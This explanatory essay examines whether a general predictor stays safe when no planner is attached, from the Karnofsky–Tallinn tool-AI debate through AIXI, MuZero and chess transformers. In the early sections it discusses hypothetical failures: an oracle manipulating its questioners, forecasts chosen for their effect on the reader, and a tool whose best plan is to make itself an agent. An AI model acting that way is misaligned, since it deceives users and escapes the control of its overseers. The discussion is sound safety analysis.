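# Whether general predictors can be kept safe by withholding a planner

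## Predictors, planners and the proposal to leave the planner out

Several proposals for making powerful artificial intelligence safe involve building a system that only predicts, leaving out the part that chooses actions to reach a goal. Such a system could forecast the effects of a drug, a law or a change to a computer program, and people would decide what to do about the forecast. The main objection, about as old as the idea, is that anyone with a good enough predictor can add the missing part, perhaps with very little work, and that companies and armies have reasons to do so. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the builder leaves out and how hard it is for someone else to put it back.

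A *predictor* is a system that outputs probabilities for events, or for the continuation of a text, and does not itself select its outputs to bring about an outcome. An example would be a part of a phone's route finder that takes a road, a day and an hour and returns a probability for each possible travel time. A *world model* is a predictor that can also forecast what would follow from an action, including actions that rarely occur in its data. The difference matters because records mix up the effects of an action with the reasons people had for taking it. If drivers use a certain farm track only when floods close the main road, every recorded trip on the track is slow, and a predictor that only reproduces the record will predict a slow trip on a dry day too.

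A *planner* is any procedure that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks those that serve a goal. In the phone, it is the code that runs the forecast for each candidate route and keeps the quickest. An *agent* has a goal, chooses actions to reach it and can carry them out, as a self-driving car does once a passenger has entered a destination. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. The car can steer and brake, while the phone can draw on a screen. The phone's route finder therefore has a predictor and a planner, but it cannot steer the car.

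### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took Google Maps as his model for safe AI. In 2011 he was assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to ensure those goals were benign, or "Friendly". *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) covers a call and six weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who defended the institute's work. Karnofsky opened by arguing that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after different possible actions, its designers can have it report the calculation and do nothing more.

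He sketched this as a program twice, five days apart, and the two sketches differ in an important way. The sketch of 13 May has two lines. A prediction function takes the data and a hypothetical action, and the program prints the prediction. That is a world model with a screen: the user thinks up the actions and judges the results. In the sketch of 18 May the program builds a scoring function from what the user has typed, runs the prediction function on every possible action, scores each predicted outcome, and keeps the best. With $D$ for a fixed body of data, $f$ for the prediction function and $U$ for the score, it finds

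$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; U(f(a, D))$$

and reports $a^*$ along with its expected consequences. Karnofsky thought that only $f$ would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. The loop around $f$, though, is a planner.

Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the institute kept the second design. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post that reprints the passage, gives two-step instructions for a tool and for an agent. Both first calculate the action A that would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A in a form the user can understand, along with the intermediate outcomes it would cause and the other actions that score well. A *tool AI* in this sense has a planner as capable as the agent's but leaves the execution to people.

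He thought this was enough. Nothing in the two steps instructs the program as a whole to maximize P, so he saw no reason to expect the display to deceive anyone. In almost all existing software, the search and the execution are separate pieces of code, and a programmer can leave out the second. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. If more data would improve the calculation, the program could recommend collecting it, and people would decide whether to do so. A comment under the discussion post *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* refines the claim that a tool has no goal by noting that Google Maps can be described as having the goal of making some pixels represent the shortest route, and no goal for anything else in the world. On that reading, a route finder is harmless partly because its score covers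 so little, and a far more general tool has less of that protection when a user types in an ambitious P.

Karnofsky called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the software escaping human control.

On 13 May, Tallinn raised a different worry, that somebody could connect a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal to the predictor. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Two weeks later he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would be rather trivial. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure because a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

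The two men nearly agreed on the engineering but disagreed about how people would behave. Karnofsky compared turning a tool into an agent to hooking Google Maps up to a car's controls, which he called neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Driverless taxis have since proved hard to build, as he expected, but very tempting. He argued in 2012 that anyone who launched an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against such people. Tallinn expected rival groups to feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later developed this idea into a general economic argument. By the end of June, Tallinn doubted that the first general AI would be a tool, have no side effects and never be used to create another kind of AI. He put the chance below 10 percent because of the number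 of conditions alone, and probably below 1 percent on all the evidence. Karnofsky thought his position would sound more reasonable in his own words, but he accepted Tallinn's summary of it as close enough.

### Oracles

The tool closely resembles an older proposal, the Oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, which credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the paper's topics include physical isolation ("boxing"), the risk that the oracle manipulates the people who question it, the choice of questions that are safe to ask, and utility indifference, which means adjusting a system's goals so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing some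 event.

Karnofsky complained that the paper assumed an agent in a box, a system with its own drive that its keepers must contain. His tool was supposed to need no box because it had no drive. The three designs differ in whether they have a goal and how long it lasts. A boxed oracle has a standing goal and can act only by speaking. Karnofsky's tool takes on the user's goal for a single calculation. A pure predictor has no goal that its answers serve, even for a single question. Some years later, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected similarly to the habit of picturing every advanced AI as a rational agent that maximizes utility.

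### Yudkowsky's reply: the display is a choice too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argued before 2012 that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, since it has to decide which information to acquire and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. In a longer reply in 2012, Yudkowsky went through the second sketch piece by piece.

He pointed out that no program can run through all possible actions, so the loop must contain some clever way of finding good plans without looking at most of them. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed decades of mathematics and purpose-built programs to show that 20 moves suffice for every position, even though checking any one proposed solution is easy. A tool that beat people at problems like this would have to do original research, which is much more than the term "prediction function" suggests.

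Yudkowsky mainly criticized the last step, the report. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of positions. A future tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check the claim by reading the sequence. Requiring plans that the user can understand would force the programmers to define a good explanation. If the standard is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs, the program can meet it with a self-fulfilling forecast. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that he will soon die of it, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the standard is how good the final outcome is, a false explanation that leads the user there will score well. Under either standard, the program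 chooses its words by their predicted effect on the reader, so it is planning how to influence the reader.

*Tools versus agents*, an essay from the same debate, makes a related point about the ranked list. The top entry for curing a disease will be something like "implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician", rather than "kill all humans". The user has to work out where those steps lead, and the list may not include any acceptable plans.

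Karnofsky answered that software developers constantly face this difficulty and usually overcome it. Nobody could follow the raw calculations inside Google Maps, yet the map on the screen lets a driver see the route and why it makes sense. Developers build such interfaces and improve them by trial, and he saw no reason why that would stop working. Yudkowsky replied with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its makers would have had a hard time explaining any single recommendation. Others proposed that the program search only for the best plan, and that a fixed routine then display the plan without optimizing its presentation.

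That last answer seems right to me about deception. A fixed display cannot be shaped to manipulate the reader, but it also cannot adapt to what the reader fails to understand, so for hard problems the user must again take the plan on faith. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore weaker against a program that returns only probabilities than against one that recommends and explains.

He also denied that tools are the normal form of software. A computer reallocates memory without asking permission, a car changes its fuel mix without putting up a message, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. We overlook such software because it doesn't wait for us.

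### Armstrong's argument: the best plan may be an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, considers a tool AI asked to find the best plan for some goal using its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it may be far better at getting things done than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the top-scoring plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan's advantage over the others grows with the AI's capability. The plan might do this less directly, by copying the software into an agent's design as a side effect or by arranging matters so that people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

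The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for where a plan ranks. Armstrong introduced the argument as a somewhat weaker one, and readers challenged it. One objected that a tool is passive, and that if it were told to do a finite task and stop, it would be disobeying if it set up an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits how long the program runs, but not what the plan contains. The same reader remarked that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. When another reader pressed him, Armstrong said that the conclusion held in a toy setup, and that working out how far it applied to real systems was a much longer project.

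Armstrong's conclusion requires a search over open-ended plans, including changes to the AI. Google Maps can only propose routes, so "connect me to the car" is not among the options it scores. Karnofsky's second sketch includes an open-ended search, since it runs over all possible actions. His first sketch contains no search, so a person would have to ask it what would happen if somebody built an agent out of it.

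### Three things a builder can withhold

"Leaving out the planner" thus covers several different decisions.

| What the builder withholds | What the system still has | What another person would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Execution and affordances | A predictor, a goal and a search | A connection from the recommendation to a motor, a browser or a bank account |
| The goal and the search over actions | A predictor, perhaps a full world model | A score for outcomes and a loop over candidate actions |
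| Training that rewards consequences | A predictor whose training never favoured an output for its effects | Further training that does |

Karnofsky's tool of 2012 withholds only execution and affordances. His two-line program of May 2011 withholds the goal and the search as well.

The bottom row concerns the inside of the predictor. Tallinn told Karnofsky that, in the longer program, the prediction function worried him because it might contain sub-procedures with aims of their own, such as being right, and might grab resources to pursue them. Karnofsky replied that a prediction can be a plain calculation, like any complex formula that a computer evaluates today. Which of them is right may depend on the training. If a company trains its route finder on recorded trips and corrects it only for error, the training doesn't favour forecasts for their effect on drivers. If the company also trains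 it to raise the share of drivers who accept its suggestions, the training will favour travel times that make those suggestions look good. The forecasts will then steer people, although no programmer wrote a planner. *Consequence-invariant training* rules this out by allowing no training signal to depend on what a deployed prediction causes in the world. It is central to Scientist AI, the most developed current design for a predictor without a planner.

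Execution and search sit outside the predictor, so anyone who can query it can try to add them. Undoing the training takes more access, either to the model's parameters or to a developer's service that lets customers train it further.

### Putting the planner back

A language model is a predictor that developers train on text to output probabilities for what comes next. There are four easy ways to add the planner that its builder left out. An *action query* is a question to the predictor about what would follow from an action, or what a competent agent would do next. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. A *scaffold* is ordinary code around the model that feeds it a goal, carries out its outputs and returns the results to it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the model on a smaller set of examples or rewards.

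How far any such case counts against withholding a planner depends first on how much labour and computing the planner takes compared with making the predictor. Both matter, because Karnofsky's loop takes only a few lines to write but would take forever to run over all possible actions. If the planner takes a thousandth of the resources that the predictor did, leaving it out amounts to little more than asking everyone who has the predictor not to add one. If the two take similar resources, the builder has withheld something substantial.

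It also matters whether only the original developer could add a planner, or any paying customer could, or anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are free to copy, run and alter.

The remaining question is what adding a planner makes possible beyond what a person could already do by asking the predictor questions and acting on the answers. Tallinn and Karnofsky both thought Tallinn's master program would take little work to build, but Karnofsky doubted it could do much if it could only send packets.

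## AIXI: adding a planner to an ideal predictor

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, by taking the most general predictor known to theory and adding a rule for choosing actions. Nobody can run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. But it separates the predictor from the planner more clearly than most working systems do, so we can see what each part contributes and how much more it takes to add a planner once the predictor exists.

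### The predictor

Ray Solomonoff developed the predictor in the 1960s as a general method for continuing a sequence of symbols. The method takes every computer program that would print the sequence seen so far and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability that a symbol comes next is the share of the total weight held by programs that print it next. For example, if only two programs fit the data, a 20-bit program that prints 0 next and a 23-bit program that prints 1 next, their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9.

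*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the method as a universal, though incomputable, solution to all passive prediction problems. A problem is passive if the forecast has no effect on what comes next, as with the weather. An agent's actions do have an effect, so Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, changed the programs so that each takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observation and reward that the environment returns. The reward is a number that measures how well things are going.

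This extended predictor learns quickly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that if the shortest program for the true environment has $K$ bits, the expected total squared error of the forecasts over all time is at most $K \ln 2$, or about 693 for 1,000 bits. The bound holds only for forecasts about the actions the agent takes, but a planner also has to assess the actions it passes over.

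### The planner

At time $t$, AIXI picks the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \bigl[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is a universal computer, and $m$ is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead. It is easiest to read from the right.

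- The last sum is the predictor. It runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions so far and some imagined later ones, prints exactly the observations and rewards seen so far followed by one imagined future. The total weight of these programs is that future's probability, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice.
- The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
- The sum over $o_{t+m} r_{t+m}$ averages over what might come back after the last action.
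- The $\max$ to its left picks the best last action, given everything seen by then.
- The same pair of operations repeats back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the action to take now.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose equally well at every later step with whatever it has learned by then.

One of the test games in the paper by Veness and colleagues shows why the maximizing and averaging alternate. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the gold door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening a door at once has an expected value of −45. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe raises it to −7.5. An agent that looks three steps ahead can listen twice, then open a door if the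 two reports agree and listen again if they don't, for an expected value of about +2.7. The third action depends on what the agent has heard, so a planner that fixed all its actions in advance would miss this plan.

Hutter did not claim that this part of the design was new. He wrote that when the true probabilities are known, it is "the essence of sequential decision theory", which von Neumann, Morgenstern and Bellman had developed by the 1950s. He replaced the true probabilities with the universal predictor. Karnofsky's 2011 loop has the same structure, except that the user types in the score, whereas AIXI gets its goal from rewards given by people or something else in the environment.

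### Observing and intervening

Medical records can mislead a planner in the same way that the record of trips on the farm track misled a predictor about dry days. For example, a hospital might have 200 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 90 of the mild patients and 10 of the severe ones, and leave the other 100 untreated.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
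| Mild cases | 90% of 90 recover (81) | 95% of 10 recover (9.5) |
| Severe cases | 30% of 10 recover (3) | 40% of 90 recover (36) |
| All | 84 of 100 | 45.5 of 100 |

A predictor given only data on treatment and recovery will assign a treated patient an 84 percent chance of recovery, which is correct for the next patient whom doctors choose to treat. Yet the drug lowers the recovery rate in both groups. If the hospital gave it to everyone, 60 percent would recover, compared with 67.5 percent if it gave it to no one. Treated patients did better because doctors mostly chose people who would have recovered anyway. A planner that compared the 84 percent forecast for treated patients with the 45.5 percent forecast for untreated ones would prescribe the drug to everyone, and 7.5 more patients in every hundred would fail to recover than if no one took it.

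Hutter's programs take actions as inputs and earn no weight for predicting them. In the version that Veness and colleagues built, the learning code adds the agent's action to the history but doesn't update the statistics that forecast it. Doing the same wouldn't correct a predictor trained on the hospital's records, since "84 percent if treated" would still fit them well. AIXI avoids this error because it chooses its own actions using only the history that its predictor also has, so nothing hidden, such as a doctor's glance at the patient, can influence both the action and the result. Veness and colleagues also had their agent begin by acting at random at least 90 percent of the time, much as a clinical trial does when assigning treatments. A predictor trained on other people's behaviour has neither advantage, unless its data include whatever those people were responding to.

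### What the search costs to run

Computing AIXI's equation directly means visiting every possible future. With 4 actions, 10 possible observations (each with its reward) and 10 steps, every step multiplies the number of futures by 40, so the tree has $40^{10}$ leaves, or about $10^{16}$. A computer that checked a billion leaves per second would need four months for one decision, and an eleventh step would increase that to 13 years. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, that is at least as intelligent, by his own measure, as any agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes time $t$ per step, but its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. Even for programs of 100 bytes, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{241}$.

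Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's predictor and planner with approximations that a workstation could run, and called the result MC-AIXI-CTW. For the predictor they used context tree weighting, a data compression method that averages over all models that forecast the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Their planner, which takes 36 lines of pseudocode, uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible futures instead of listing them all. It tries promising actions more often, draws each observation from the predictor, continues with random actions to the horizon, and then updates the average reward at each tree node it passed through.

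By their estimates, predicting one step of a simulated future takes about as much computing time as learning from one real step, so planning and learning can be compared directly. In the table, predicted steps are the number of simulated futures multiplied by the search horizon set for the learning phase.

| Game | Real steps learned from | Predicted steps per decision | Search time per decision |
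|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 500 | 0.1 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 22,500 | 4.1 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 6,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 125,000 | 10.6 s |

With the resources that gave near-optimal play, a single decision in Kuhn poker took about a ten-thousandth of the work of learning the game. In Tiger, a single decision took about five times as much work as all the learning, and the agent has to repeat that work at every move.

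Veness and colleagues found that a cruder planner, which builds no tree, often did almost as well. For each possible first action, it simulates many random continuations, then picks the action with the best average reward. With the same number of simulations, it came within 0.05 points per step of the full search in seven of eight games. The exception was a version of Tiger in which the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger properly only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. There the tree search averaged 3.97 points per step and the crude planner −0.97, about what an agent would get by sitting and listening forever. Veness and colleagues attributed the close results to their modest choice of games, in which an accurate predictor mattered more than planning many steps ahead.

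Their hardest test was a Pac-Man game in which the agent could see only what was near it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its play improved with more experience and with more search. They thought it unrealistic to expect the predictor to cope with real-world images or sound.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own choices

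A search throws away most of its work, since after each observation it has to start again. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent, Self-AIXI, that stores the work in a second predictor. The first predictor, $\xi$, forecasts the environment as in AIXI. The second, $\zeta$, learns from the agent's past choices to forecast what the agent itself will do. At each step Self-AIXI takes

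$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $h$ is the history and $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. A route finder built this way would ask which turn is best if the driver takes it and then drives as usual. When the driver takes a better turn, that becomes part of what "as usual" means, and the next comparison starts from a higher standard.

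With 4 actions, Self-AIXI compares 4 numbers, one for each action, whereas AIXI's tree had $10^{16}$ leaves. Those numbers are much harder to predict than the next observation because each one sums up a whole future. Catt and colleagues therefore describe the change as shifting effort from planning to prediction.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run. The proof requires that the agent's own way of choosing be among the possibilities that $\zeta$ considers. It also requires a condition on the actions that the agent doesn't take, which they conjecture to be true except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample to the general claim. For any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and then relies on a model of its own behaviour, there is an environment and a way of measuring program length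 for which the agent never becomes optimal. This could happen when a reward requires a long run of actions that the agent never takes. The agent will keep predicting that it won't take them, so no single step in that direction will look worthwhile.

Later papers give the idea stronger theoretical support. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the condition that Catt and colleagues had to conjecture. They also define an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts its own future reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small share of random choices. Kim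 and Lee write that AIQI does not plan. It never simulates a future, but picking the action with the best predicted result is still planning of the simplest kind. One line of code would therefore turn a system that only forecasts its operator's profit after each possible trade into a trader.

The experiments by Catt and colleagues test much less than their theory covers. They kept the tree search of MC-AIXI-CTW, with 500 simulations per decision, and changed only how the simulated futures continue, replacing random actions with predictions of the agent's own choices. Over 10,000 steps, the new version did better in three of five games (in Tiger, for example, it scored 0.5 points per step against −0.29) and about equally well in the other two. Each result comes from a single run. The results show that self-prediction can make search more efficient, but not that it can replace search.

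### Cheap to write, not always cheap to run

The search in MC-AIXI-CTW gives the predictor an imagined history and an action, and gets back a sampled observation and reward, without needing access to the predictor's internals. It can query the predictor 125,000 times before a single action, such as opening a door, which no person with the same predictor would do. For small problems, then, AIXI supports the objection to predictor-only design, because the planner is old mathematics and a few dozen lines of code, and the rest of the agent's ability comes from the predictor.

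Adding a planner to AIXI is easy largely because the predictor is assumed to be ideal. AIXI can query its predictor freely, while each of those 125,000 queries to a real one may take computing time or money. The ideal predictor has also learned from the agent's own actions and rewards. Self-AIXI needs a long record of its own choices, which somebody would have to let it make. A real predictor also makes errors that a planner will tend to exploit, since the planner is more likely to choose an action whose results the predictor overrates. Learned world models for board games and Atari had to work under these conditions. The hospital's predictor would fail under them, however good its forecasts, because its records never included how ill the patients were.

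## Go, chess and Atari: planning with a learned model

The search that Veness and colleagues attached to their predictor handled games about as hard as tic-tac-toe. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined the same kind of search with large neural networks and beat the best human players at Go. It then built a program that had to learn how each game works. Researchers have run these programs with and without the search, which shows how much a planner adds to a trained network and how well the planner performs when the network's forecasts are wrong.

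### Tree search, step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. Its neural network takes a Go position and predicts a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to explore a small part of the tree of possible games, running many simulations of three steps each.

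1. *Select.* The simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score
$$Q + c \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}$$
where $Q$ is the average value found so far below that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number that tried any move from that position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.
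2. *Expand.* When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, giving its value and the probabilities of the moves that could follow.
3. *Back up.* The program includes the new value in the average of every move on the path.

Suppose that $c$ is 1 and that 15 simulations have already passed through a position with three possible moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average value | Score |
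|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.01 |

The next simulation tries B. If it ends in a position that the network values at −0.70, B's average falls to 0.10 and its score to 0.30, so the following simulation goes back to A, which now scores 0.32. In a match, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The agent that Veness and colleagues built finished each simulation with random moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses its network's estimate of a position's value. AlphaGo Zero also has the rules of Go written into it, so it can compute exactly which position a move leads to, and its network only has to judge positions.

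### What search added to AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. When the program played the network's most probable move without searching, it rated 3,055. With 5 seconds of search per move, on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), the same network rated 5,185. If the Elo formula held over so large a gap, the version with search would be favored by about 200,000 to 1. For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144, and the one that defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, rated 3,739.

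Searching during a single game took far less computation than training. DeepMind trained the network for 40 days on 29 million games that the program played against itself. Each move in those games took 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts around 200 moves, one machine would have needed more than 70 years to do the searching for self-play. When the program plays a game in which it makes 100 moves at 5 seconds each, it searches for about eight minutes.

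But running the planner took up nearly all of those 70 years. At every position the search picked better moves than the network would have picked alone, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated. Someone with only the finished network could restore the search with modest effort, but training the network this way required a planner.

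Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players on an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in professional games, against 49.0 percent for the network that had learned from self-play. Yet when both used the same search, the self-play program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. The strength that a planner adds therefore depends on what the predictor has learned to predict.

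### MuZero learns its own model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took away the rules. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

$$s^0 = h(\text{observations}), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The first, $h$, turns what the program has seen, such as recent screens of an Atari game, into a list of numbers $s^0$. The second, $g$, takes those numbers and an imagined action $a^k$ and predicts the immediate reward and a new list of numbers. The third, $f$, takes any such list and predicts the probabilities of the next actions and the value of the situation. The tree search is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, but uses $g$ instead of the rules of the game.

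DeepMind trained MuZero's three functions together to predict rewards, values and the search's choices up to five steps ahead. MuZero doesn't have to predict the next screen, so its internal state can represent the game in any way that helps with those predictions. It checks the legality of moves only at the real position. Deeper in the search tree, it relies on the network having learned not to propose moves that never occur.

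MuZero was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and matched it in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games it set a new record, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It still scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player earns points only after a long, exact series of moves. Human testers averaged 4,753 in that game. A likely reason is that the program rarely or never reached rewards in its own play, so the model trained on that play could not guide the search toward them.

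DeepMind again used most of its hardware to play the training games, with search at every move, rather than to train the network. For each board game, it used 1,000 TPUs for play and 16 for training. Atari needed only 50 simulations per move, compared with 800 in the board games, and for each Atari game DeepMind used 32 TPUs for play and 8 for training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program more and more time to search. In Go, it kept getting stronger up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as much search as it had used in training, and it did as well as a program using the true rules. In Atari, the scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly, which they attributed to a less accurate model. The Atari program also did well without search, choosing moves directly from the network's probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)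 lists later versions of the method for games with chance events and for learning from recorded data.

### Where planning pays

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero's uses of search separately on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

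| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Switching off the search after training lowered the score by about a tenth, while an agent that never used tree search scored less than half as much as the full agent. Hamrick and colleagues found that search after training helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. For the other tasks, they suggest it may be sensible to skip it and save the computing time.

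They also found that deep search was mostly unnecessary for learning. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training did reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. By the end of training, the network has learned much of what the search found, so on most of these tasks, a builder who publishes the trained network without the search withholds rather little of the agent's ability.

### A grandmaster without search

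Chess is a stronger example, because the network need not have played any games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and, at a twentieth of a second each, took 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.

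A few lines of code run the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and play the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Against people on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Few of the positions it faced could have been in its training data, since almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before.

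Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among chess programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. The tournament's ratings are not comparable with those on Lichess.

| Program | Network's most probable move | Best move after one step of comparison | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
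| Transformer trained on Stockfish | not in the tournament | 2,299 | not in the tournament |

Tree search still adds 440 to 480 points to a one-step comparison, and the transformer remains about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from. But it almost matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations on chess puzzles, solving 95.4 percent to AlphaZero's 95.6 percent. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that it came this close only with a particular way of scoring errors in training, which Ruoss and colleagues adopted. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, says that Ruoss and colleagues set out to copy a search algorithm rather than to build the strongest possible player. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, trained on games played with search, won all five of its games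 against a strong amateur while choosing each move with one pass through the network.

AlphaGo Zero and MuZero learned from the results of their own moves, so their training rewarded consequences. The transformer learned only to match a fixed set of labels, and nothing its predictions caused affected it, so its training was consequence-invariant. Such training may well keep a predictor from acquiring aims of its own, but it doesn't prevent people from getting grandmaster-level chess out of the predictor by looping over the legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues published the data, code and trained parameters, so anyone can do this.

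Stockfish had already done the planning before training began. A general predictor that learns from records of good planners, such as published games of chess masters or decisions of successful companies, could pick up some of their skill in the same way, though such records are much less complete than 15 billion engine estimates.

### Small errors and long plans

Go and chess are favourable cases because their rules are exact. Elsewhere a planner has to rely on a learned model, whose errors add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the rest of the forecast, a 10-step forecast is right 90 percent of the time, but a 100-step forecast only 37 percent ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Getting 100 steps right 90 percent of the time takes 99.9 percent accuracy per step. The calculation overstates the problem for some tasks, since many mistakes don't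 matter, and a program that plans again after every real move, as MuZero does, starts each forecast from the true situation. Accumulated errors are a serious problem when the plan has to be right before the first step, as with a rocket launch.

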